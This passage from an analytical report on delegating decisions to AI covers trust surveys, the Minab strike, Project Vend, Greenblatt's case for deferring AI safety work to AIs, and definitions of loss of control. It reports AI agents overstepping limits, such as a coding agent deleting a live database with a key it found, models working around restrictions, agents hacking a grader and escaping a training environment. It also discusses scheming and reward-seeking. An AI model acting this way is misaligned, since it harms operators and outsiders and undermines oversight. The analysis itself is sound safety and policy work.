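Kapoor and Narayanan (2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*) draw a more optimistic conclusion from this year's misconduct on live systems. In one case, OpenAI agents hacked another company to find out how they were being graded. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and the public learned about them while they were still far from causing serious harm. If abilities grow gradually, clumsy schemers should appear before skilled ones, and the clumsy ones' failures will serve as a warning. Kapoor and Narayanan think additional effort is more likely to help if it goes into controlling what agents can do than into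 alignment.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is less reassured by the current record. She argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests companies report. On this view, the absence of proven scheming is weak evidence that models don't scheme, because the tests that should detect it may not work.

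Both sides have a point, and for strategic advice the disagreement depends on whether anyone would notice a clumsy attempt at scheming. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is fairly convincing for hacking, because intruders leave records on other people's computers and the victims have every reason to investigate. It is much weaker for a delegate that nudges a ministry towards one supplier. The ministry would get a working payment network at a somewhat higher price and probably wouldn't investigate.

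The evidence for reward-seeking is much stronger than the evidence for scheming. Even a delegator who doubts that AI systems scheme has reason to ask her supplier what its graders rewarded, and whether anyone scored the model's strategic advice by how the strategies turned out.

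## Surveys and incident reports from organisations that already delegate

Many organisations already let AI systems shape their decisions, although nobody can yet test the systems' loyalty well. Surveys give some idea of how much these organisations' leaders trust AI, and published incidents show what can happen when they trust it.

### Which employees trust AI over themselves

In August 2026, the workplace research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, gives the results by rank:

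| Position | Respondents | Trust AI more than their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Other employees | 2,952 | 16.3% |

Charter's report says executives hand their thinking to AI "more than anyone", but on this question managers were two points ahead. Chance could easily explain that difference, but not the gap between either group and everyone else.

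These figures don't show that a third of executives are overconfident, because trusting AI more than oneself is a mistake only if the AI is worse at the decisions one has in mind. The question was about work decisions, which could mean anything from wording a memo to closing a factory. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the report, says that AI is good at the summaries leaders need and weaker on the specific problems their staff face. If he is right, some of the difference in trust between ranks is justified. Peck also points out that the survey measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI advice when a decision matters.

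Executives are also more likely than workers to say they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it (81% versus 71%), according to *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026). That is only mildly reassuring, since the Claude Code testers reviewed the commands they approved and still missed most of the dangerous ones.

The most troubling result is that executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use AI output they doubted. The underlying percentages aren't available, so this could mean, for example, 10% of executives against 3% of workers, or 66% against 20%. Elliott thinks executives do it because they are less likely to lose their jobs over a mistake. An executive who doubts the output has judged the evidence correctly and uses it anyway, so this isn't strictly overconfident delegation. Better calibration wouldn't change her behaviour, though holding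 her accountable for the result might.

Surveys by companies that sell software deserve less weight. Batchelder cites one from 2025 by SAP, in which 74% of executives trusted AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports another, commissioned by the software company SAS, in which nearly 90% of 2,700 "decision-makers" in 28 countries said that AI agents play some decision-making role in their organisations. That category is broad enough to include an agent that sorts invoices. Only 66% said they trusted such agents, so some organisations seem to be delegating to them without much confidence in them.

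### What people want to keep for themselves

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do, assuming it could do the whole task. The 45 tasks came from everyday life and work, such as booking travel or managing money, and none was strategic. Each person judged nine of them. Participants wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They chose full delegation most often for communication (25%), compared with 11% for workplace tasks. For mental health and emotional support, they chose no delegation in 32% of cases.

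Trust in the AI predicted these preferences better than anything else. After accounting for other differences, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with almost half a point more delegation. Once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust and the other factors, people were no less willing to delegate tasks that affected the well-being of those they cared about. If executives choose the same way, they may not become more cautious just because a decision could hurt their employees, though nobody has tested this for strategic decisions.

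Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps some control. Respondents asked the AI to help or work alongside them in two thirds of the written answers, but explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule what it did in only 9%. Some probably took that right for granted, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, not how they would check it. An organisation that designs its oversight around what users ask for might still leave that right out.

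All the respondents had used AI before, and 62% viewed it positively, so the public as a whole may want to delegate less.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US forces were planning strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System software, and more than 1,000 targets were hit within 24 hours.

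Maven's tasks were operational. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said the system merged radar, satellite and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the best-placed unit to strike each target and generated plans of attack, but people still had to judge whether striking those targets would win the war.

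Reports broadly agree on how the school came to be on a target list. The building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. The school later had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a US intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. The targeting database still listed the site as military.

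The US government has been slow to confirm any of this. Associated Press (2026) established that at least one US missile hit the school, but in July the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has held it since. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

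The dispute is over how much AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human intelligence work. On their account, the compound was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had scrutinised. Human reviewers would have looked at the compound again one or two days before the strike. AI might even have prevented the mistake, since an ordinary internet search would have turned up the school.

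Six months later, officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that the causes included rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, as well as the outdated intelligence, according to Chennamkulath's summary in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also lists cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, though its headline mentions only the AI.

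Sources also disagree about what Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) says that it "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest.

The two explanations of the strike are compatible. People failed to update the record, and a faster process may then have left too little time for anyone to notice. The error had already gone unnoticed for years under slower procedures, so human review didn't guarantee that it would be caught, though a final check before an attack should be more thorough than routine database maintenance. In either case, this was an honest error combined with too much faith that somebody would catch it. The children and their families, who had no part in the decision to use Maven, suffered the consequences.

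Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could work well if the AI compares each record with recent images and public sources, but an AI check that relied on the same outdated database would repeat the database's errors.

Strikes in the war hit 13,000 targets within a month, and by July the regional commander had reportedly said that the list was mostly exhausted. In November, Iran was still attacking US forces and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A system that is very good at finding targets can make striking them look like progress, even if nobody asks it for a strategy. But US commanders also ran short of targets in Korea and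 Afghanistan, long before Maven, so AI may have accelerated an old mistake without causing it.

### Agents with more access than anyone intended

The next case involved delegated work, not strategy, but it shows how an agent's reach can exceed what its delegator has in mind. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, it had a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, working in a test environment. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes what happened:

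1. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and decided to fix it without asking.
2. It found an access key for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file.
3. It used the key to delete a storage volume that held the live customer-facing database, along with the backups.

The deletion took about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. The only real barrier would have been a confirmation step, which the cloud platform didn't require. The agent later wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated, but a language model can write a plausible confession that doesn't accurately explain why it acted.

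PocketOS suffered the consequences of its own delegation, but in other incidents this year agents affected outsiders who had delegated nothing. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In the UK AISI hacking exercise, where Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed, the model also had internet access and targeted a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted.

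These organisations know far more about AI than most delegators do, and they still misjudged what their agents could reach. A written rule against touching live systems works only if the agent obeys it. Withholding keys and connections makes those systems hard to reach even if the agent ignores the rule. Such limits are harder to arrange for a strategic adviser, because it causes harm through the people who follow its advice.

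### AI systems that run businesses or sit on boards

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. Wheeler and colleagues write that in the first month the model invented payment details, priced items below cost and gave discounts to anyone who argued for them. Anthropic bore the losses, which were small.

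The shop did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic also made another AI system chief executive, but this supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both systems ran on Claude, so the supervisor may have shared the shopkeeper's tendency to please people.

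Project Vend is therefore a modest example of delegation that went well after a bad start. It had two advantages that strategic delegation usually lacks. The owner could see within days whether an item had sold at a loss, and could tolerate the shop failing while working out what to fix.

A few institutions have given AI systems formal positions. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement. A month later, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI would join its board with a vote. These appointments don't show how many decisions either system makes or whether they are good. One vote among several seldom decides the outcome. An executive who privately does whatever a chatbot recommends has delegated far more without announcing it.

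### What the cases leave out

We can't tell from these incidents how often delegation fails, because there is no count of the times it went smoothly. Suppose newspapers report 50 cases of agents deleting a company's data. The failure rate is one in 1,000 if companies ran agents on 50,000 projects, but one in a million if they ran them on 50 million. A company that could tolerate one failure in 100,000 projects should use the agents only in the second case, and it can't tell from the 50 reports which case applies.

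The reports are also a skewed sample. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, and a bombed school draws journalists from around the world. But if an AI system persuades a company to enter the wrong market, the company may blame the economy. Developers that search their own records will look worse than those that don't, so Anthropic's disclosures may reflect how hard it looked as much as how its models compare with others.

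Reports of successes are selective in a different way, since suppliers and proud executives have reason to publicise them. Even honest success stories usually don't compare the outcome with what people would have done. Decisions people make without AI also go badly wrong. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 an overwhelmed crew on a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Organisations could act on this by recording every important decision in which AI played a part, including those that turned out well, so that after a few years they would at least know how many there had been.

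Blaming the AI can also be an excuse. In the Minab case, blaming the software takes some attention away from whoever failed to update the database, while blaming the analysts protects the people who chose and defended the software. Most of the accounts come from unnamed officials, so outsiders can't easily adjust for these motives.

### Who answers for a delegated decision

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects this excuse. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools", including the idea that they break loose and have desires of their own. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, quotes him comparing an AI agent to a hammer and saying that the person who uses it should suffer the consequences. Ferguson also said that in many supposed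 escapes, audit trails showed that the agents had only followed instructions.

That factual claim is too sweeping, but his legal conclusion doesn't depend on it. The PocketOS agent broke its written instructions, but it used access that people had left available to it. Brinsa uses the case to divide responsibility among three parties. The developer decides how a system behaves by default and when it asks for confirmation, the company that deploys it supplies the access, and the user makes the request. The user's request in the PocketOS case may have been harmless, so looking only for the person who "wielded the hammer" would miss the developer's and the company's decisions.

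Ferguson's record suggests that he wouldn't hold developers responsible for everything customers do with their products. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake reviews. According to Brinsa, he argued that the maker of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer intends something illegal. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr. By the same logic, a company that fixes prices on an AI strategist's advice would probably be solely liable, unless the supplier knew about the price-fixing.

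As Brinsa notes, Ferguson's remarks are not law. But according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, the FTC already has power over unfair and deceptive business practices and has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, what the agent had permission to do and what limits applied.

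Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony in which the law professor Paul Ohm argued that US hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents because they apply only when a person acts intentionally. If a company's agent breaks into a website that nobody told it to access, prosecutors may find no one with the required intent.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when the delegator sets only a goal. People in the die-roll experiments cheated most when they could tell a program to maximise profit without saying how. Delegators could protect themselves by specifying less if courts looked for an explicit order, but not if courts treated the goal as permission for whatever followed.

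Logs are better at recording an AI system's actions than the influence of its advice. They can show that an agent used a certain key at a certain time, but for a merger they may show only that a system recommended it and a board agreed, which leaves the board formally responsible. Courts applying EU law can look beyond such an approval. The Court of Justice, for example, treated a credit score as the real decision because banks relied on it so strongly.

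After the Minab strike, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for accountability within the US military for using outdated intelligence. Earlier experiments found that holding people accountable for accuracy can reduce their over-reliance on machines. But this works only if people can check what they approve. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators reviewing targets have an "exceedingly small" window to check them, and punishing operators for bad approvals wouldn't give them more time.

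## The argument for handing the management of AI risk to AIs

Operators who review military targets already have too little time to check them, and some AI safety researchers expect AI developers to have too little time to check their own systems. These researchers propose handing AI systems most of the work of keeping AI safe, including the strategic decisions. Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out one version in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). Nobody has built the systems he discusses yet, so his argument depends on its premises and not on experiments.

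### What the AIs would take over

Greenblatt envisions AIs doing three jobs. They would do nearly all the research needed to make the next generation of AI systems more capable and more loyal. They would deal with outside threats, such as a rival developer's disloyal system, a hostile state or terrorists using AI. They would also make the strategic decisions, such as when to build a more capable system and how to divide effort between that work and safety.

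People would keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the world. The AIs would have to stay "corrigible" to some group of people, which means following its orders, telling it the truth, and letting it change them or shut them down. But in what Greenblatt calls full deference, people couldn't contain the AIs if the AIs stopped complying, so the group's formal authority would be real only as long as the AIs respected it.

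Deference can also be partial. A developer might let AIs run safety research unsupervised while people still decide strategy, or keep weak checks that would catch only some kinds of disloyalty. Greenblatt expects developers to rely fully on AIs for some tasks well before they do so for everything.

### Competitive pressure to delegate

Greenblatt thinks that refusing to defer to AIs will become less and less competitive, largely because of speed. He suggests that systems about as able as the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast and run in very many copies. Suppose a developer's agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. A hundred reviewers working eight-hour days would have less than five minutes per task, so they could approve the work but not supervise much of it.

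In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder Schulman (2023) expected similar pressure on companies, and perhaps on armies and governments, even if AI systems reliably did what people intended. AI-run companies could decide faster, and their AI staff wouldn't need to be paid or motivated as people do. He proposed a "leash", under which an AI system must ask a human before any consequential action, such as a large payment or a dismissal. Approval would count only if the human understood the reasons for the action, its benefits and its drawbacks. The AI might first have to teach the person the background and then quiz them on it.

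A leash like this could prevent the careless approvals seen among the Claude Code testers, but it would be slow, and Schulman conceded that there would be a lot of pressure to remove it. Tallinn and Ngo likewise expect competition to weaken the supervision of AI delegates. Schulman was even more worried that regulators would require human approval where it does no good. He compared this to New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied to keep them.

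This pressure matters more for some decisions than for others. A company considering a merger has to wait months for lawyers and regulators anyway, so it gains little by cutting a week of board discussion. The argument is much stronger for AI development, where a developer that waits for human approval at every step could fall behind within months.

### Why hand over to the weakest system that can do the job

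Greenblatt thinks that if developers defer to AI systems, they should choose systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed. He expects less capable systems to be less likely to scheme, and people can check their work more easily. Such systems would also do less damage if stolen, and people would have a somewhat better chance of recovering if the systems turned out to be disloyal.

A more capable system would work faster, but Greenblatt thinks this matters little because people are the bottleneck. If people need three months to prepare a safe handover, and the AIs then have to do work that would take human researchers 20 months, the whole process takes four months with a system that works 20 times as fast as the researchers and just over three with one that works 500 times as fast. The slower system could also work out whether to hand over to a more capable one, and could think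 about it for longer than people would have time to.

This plan assumes that a system can be good enough to manage AI risk without being far better than people at something dangerous. That may be false, because the job might require learning from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. A system with that ability could train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that the job doesn't require it, but he isn't confident, and says this uncertainty makes deference look substantially less attractive.

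He also worries that developers will do things in the wrong order. Deferring to AIs sounds more frightening than training more powerful models, so a company may keep training them while putting off the work that would make a handover safer.

### The basin of good deference

The first AIs to take over wouldn't have to be perfect if they could improve their successors. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this works the "basin of good deference". A ball released inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, while one released outside it rolls away. The process would go like this:

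1. People build a first generation of AIs with enough loyalty and good judgement, and hand over to it.
2. That generation looks for its own flaws and for better ways to train and test a successor.
3. It decides when to build the successor, weighing the danger of moving too fast against outside threats.
4. The successor starts with fewer flaws, so it is better at finding the ones that remain.
5. Each generation repeats the process, and passes on its willingness to let people change it or shut it down.

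An invented example shows why the initial error rate matters. Suppose that one generation of AIs gets a share *e* of important safety judgements wrong, and that its successor's share is *e* × (0.5 + 2.5*e*). When *e* is very small, the error rate roughly halves in the next generation. As *e* rises, the AIs make more mistakes when repairing their successor, and above 20% the successor has a higher error rate than they do.

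| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good start | 15% | 13% | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| Borderline start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Poor start | 25% | 28% | 34% | 46% | 75% |

The good and poor starts are only ten points apart, but by the fifth generation the system with the good start is wrong 6% of the time and the one with the poor start 75%.

More capable systems may also be harder to keep loyal. If each new generation adds 2 percentage points of error, the limit on starting error falls to about 14.5%, so even the system that began at 15% slowly gets worse. If each generation adds 3 points, errors grow from any starting point and there is no basin. Greenblatt is "pretty confident" that something like the basin exists, and thinks the more plausible worry is that it is very hard to get into.

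Greenblatt says that staying in the basin could take negligible extra work, or ten times as much work as making the systems more capable. The AIs therefore need a lead over less careful rivals. He suggests that they could also gain time by lobbying for new policies, or by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them. Giving AIs that nobody can overrule the power to sabotage a foreign state is alarming, and the people who would suffer from any retaliation would have had no say in the handover.

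Overall, he estimates that, with a good start, the AIs have "a pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He gives no number for the chance of a good start. If that chance were 60%, an estimate of 90% would imply only a 54% chance of both getting a good start and managing the risks.

The estimate also leaves out scheming, because Greenblatt mostly assumes that somebody has dealt with it separately. He assumes the same about systems that behave differently because they recognise a test, which current models may already do. He acknowledges that these are large assumptions, and he thinks schemers would account for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare. So his figure mainly reflects his optimism about what happens after a successful handover, and is no reason to think that a handover would succeed.

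### Testing judgement without known answers

Strategy is the hardest of the three jobs to test. The AIs might have to decide whether to build a more powerful system before a rival does, and nobody can do a trial run of that decision. Commercial pressure probably won't produce the necessary judgement, because customers quickly notice when a system doesn't follow instructions, but not when it has poor judgement about questions that take years to settle.

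Some researchers would allow a handover only if the AIs are better than the people they replace at every part of the job, and at least as trustworthy. A developer could test the AIs' competence by removing a year of safety research from their training data and asking them to rediscover it. Greenblatt similarly suggests testing AIs in a field that people already understand, or on findings that two research institutes never published. He would also train some systems with deliberately poor human supervision and check them with better supervision. If they still did well, developers would have more reason to trust AIs on work that people can't check.

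Critics object that people can't train good judgement into a system if they can't recognise it themselves. If a panel of experts wrongly believes that a danger is decades away, and rewards the answers it finds most convincing, the AI learns to reassure the panel. This is the same problem as reward-seeking, and more training makes it worse.

Supporters of a handover reply that instead of grading an AI's conclusions, people can check whether it changes its mind sensibly when it sees new evidence, then let it reason for much longer than a person could. Forecasting could also provide test questions that eventually get an answer. These checks help, but developers can't assume that good habits on questions people can check will carry over to questions they can't. Earlier models' good calibration on multiple-choice questions didn't carry over to open forecasts.

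Even testing a system on past judgements with known answers would leave some doubt. In the invented example, a developer might have 100 such judgements and approve any system that gets at most 20 wrong. She would still approve the system with a 25% error rate about 15% of the time.

Human safety experts also disagree strongly, so it's unclear whose judgement the AIs should imitate. Greenblatt names four well-known researchers who disagree hugely, and thinks the judgement of any of them would probably be good enough. Worse judgement within that range might make the work several times slower without ruining it, and the AIs could combine several approaches. But experts rarely act on a mixture of their colleagues' views. Either they think mixing is a bad idea, or they share a bias against it that the AIs could pick up.

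### When to hand over

Greenblatt says that deferring to AIs in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be much better. Testing alone would probably be "a huge mess" if developers had only a few months. Still, he thinks a rushed handover is likely the best option left to a developer who can't get more time. With very little time, it might even make sense to defer to AIs that are probably scheming.

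This sounds reckless because in the earlier break-even calculation, wrongly keeping a decision did little harm. Here, refusing to hand over may not be safe. Suppose a handover has a 30% chance of ending in disaster, and refusing means that a less careful rival goes ahead with a 50% chance of disaster. Handing over is then the better choice, though it would be the worse one if the rival's risk were only 20%.

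The conclusion therefore depends on how a developer judges its rival, and competitors are badly placed to make that judgment. Suppose two developers each put the risk of their own handover at 30% and the risk of the other's at 50%, and agree that waiting a year would cut both to 10%. Each would prefer that both waited, but will hand over now if it expects the other to go first, so both can end up handing over now.

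A company's leaders may also have different interests from everyone else. Greenblatt imagines leaders who prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of an AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.) Such leaders would probably ignore an AI that advised them to slow down. Honest AIs might also tell employees that their company had been reckless, which would give the company a reason to train the honesty out of them.

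Developers themselves now complain about this pressure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, said he was leaving because he didn't want to contribute to the company's race with OpenAI.

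In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants laws that slow development, including speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

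Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI starts improving itself, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

The pledge still allows Anthropic to use a new model for safety research during those two weeks. At 50 times human speed, a figure Greenblatt uses for future systems, each copy could do nearly two years of work in that time. But the people checking the work would still have only two weeks, and they are the bottleneck in his argument too.

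### Whether partial deference is enough

A developer could let AIs do the research and keep the strategic decisions for people. Greenblatt accepts this as a temporary measure if the AIs are good enough at everything except strategy, although it would slow things down. He also says it might be better for people to keep the highest-level decisions and use AIs as advisers, but he doubts this would make the AIs' loyalty and judgement much less important.

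The experiments on advisers with a hidden aim support his doubt, because people kept the final decision in those experiments too. If AIs do all the research, the people deciding strategy can overrule bad advice only when they can learn about the situation without relying on the same AIs.

Partial deference still has an advantage, because a delegator needs to know much less about a system to trust it with one kind of decision than with all of them. A disloyal system that can only run experiments also has fewer ways to do harm than one that controls the budget and decides when to build its successor. But it is hard to keep the limits in place once they mean giving up significant benefits.

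AIs could also monitor one another once people can no longer monitor them. Some researchers suggest arranging them so that a few disloyal copies would set off an alarm unless all the others joined them, and rewarding AIs that report misconduct. This would give some protection against a disloyal minority, but much less if the copies had the same training and therefore the same flaws.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on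 whether people can still monitor what models do.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI's leaders that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks that loyal AIs with good judgement could safely build successors that people no longer understand. He and OpenAI's leaders could agree on a cautious first handover but still disagree about every later generation of AIs.

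OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

It's also unclear whether Greenblatt's plan would violate their commitment. Under full deference, people could still give the AIs orders, and loyal AIs would obey, but people couldn't enforce those orders. Whether that counts as surrendering control depends on what "control" means.

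## How these failures compare with "loss of control"

The term "loss of control" entered laws and official codes before it had an agreed definition. It appears in California's Senate Bill 53, in a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, and in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. In the EU code, it covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" an AI model. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, defines the term more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

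These two definitions differ on whether loss of control includes a coding agent deleting a company's live database against instructions, which has already happened more than once. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) point out that a literal reading of the EU code covers this case, because nobody could reliably direct the agent. The International AI Safety Report's definition doesn't cover it, because people regained control easily. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is broader still and includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its operators intended.

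Writers also disagree about whether only a system smarter than people could cause a loss of control. Older industries use the phrase too inconsistently to help much with a definition. In car safety it can mean a skid, and in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

### Three degrees of severity

Stix and colleagues tried to settle the meaning by looking at what people describe when they write about losing control of AI. They worked in four steps:

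1. They read 130 works and picked out 40 detailed scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions.
2. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.
3. They placed these on two dimensions: severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).
4. They divided the resulting graph into three degrees.

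| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain, under about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain with difficulty | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent damage, such as human extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion comes from a threshold that the US government once used for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. Since no scenario fell below it, Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" shouldn't include deviations. Neither a deleted database nor a failed market entry that cost a company $20 million would count.

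This is a sensible way to stop people from using the phrase for every mishap, but the evidence for the boundary is weak. The researchers selected works about the implications of future AI progress, so it isn't surprising that they found no small accidents. They also used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so the graph can't show a case where the two differ. For example, if a scheming adviser steers a ministry to a payment network that costs €200 million too much and is nearly impossible to replace, the damage is modest by national standards but very persistent.

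### What it means to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even works that discuss loss of control at length don't first establish what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals wouldn't come about anyway, the way a sunrise would. A delivery company is in control of its deliveries if it can choose where parcels should go and they reliably get there, even though it doesn't steer the trucks.

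On this account, a person or organisation needs four things to be in control:

- It can set goals, and change them when they fail or stop being worthwhile.
- It has a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting.
- It has enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way.
- The people and systems it relies on pursue compatible goals.

One also has to say who is in control and at what level. A company might lose control of its daily prices to an algorithm while its board still decides which markets to serve.

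People can lose control in this sense without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts so swamped with AI-generated fake evidence that they can no longer do their job reliably.

The definition is useful for delegation because it covers what delegators care about, which is getting the results they want. But it is too broad to distinguish much. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that such losses have long been possible. Few companies can reliably achieve their goals in a contested market, because their rivals are trying to stop them. So a company that enters one on an AI system's advice and fails may never have had control.

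### Who acts, and who could stop it

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describes a distinction that makes the comparison easier. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The table sets both beside the main ways in which delegation fails:

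| | Who acts? | Could humans reverse it? | Does it harm the delegators? | What would reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | People, on the system's advice | Usually, until they have spent the money | Yes | An independent check of the facts |
| Misstated confidence | People, who take too large a risk | Yes, for later decisions | On average | Stated odds that don't match results over many cases |
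| Advice shaped by what pleases or pays | People, on slanted advice | Yes, if they notice | Usually | Advice that changes with what the asker or grader seems to want |
| Scheming | People at first, later perhaps the system | Less and less, if the system makes itself hard to replace | Usually, perhaps without their knowledge | A covert act that leaves a trace, or a test the system doesn't recognise |
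| Many delegators sharing one error | Many organisations, each separately | Each can reverse its own choice, at a cost | Yes, and it may harm others too | A comparison of the advice that rivals received |
| Active loss of control | The AI system | With difficulty or not at all | Usually, along with outsiders | A failed attempt to correct or stop the system |
| Passive loss of control | People, by no longer overseeing the system | In principle, but less easily over time | Not necessarily | A drill in which people try to take over |

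In most failures of delegation, people carry out the harmful decision themselves, and the system may never appear to disobey. Shutting it down doesn't undo a contract that a company has already signed. Scheming comes closest to active loss of control, because a system that hides its aims can use its position as an adviser to become harder to remove. Someone who watches only for a system refusing orders would miss the advice it gave before then.

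### Two cases that pull the ideas apart

In an invented example, a family brewery asks an AI system whether to build a second plant for €30 million. The system makes an honest mistake and overestimates demand. The brewery builds the plant in three stages of €10 million each. The owners could stop after any stage, but they complete all three and the brewery goes bankrupt.

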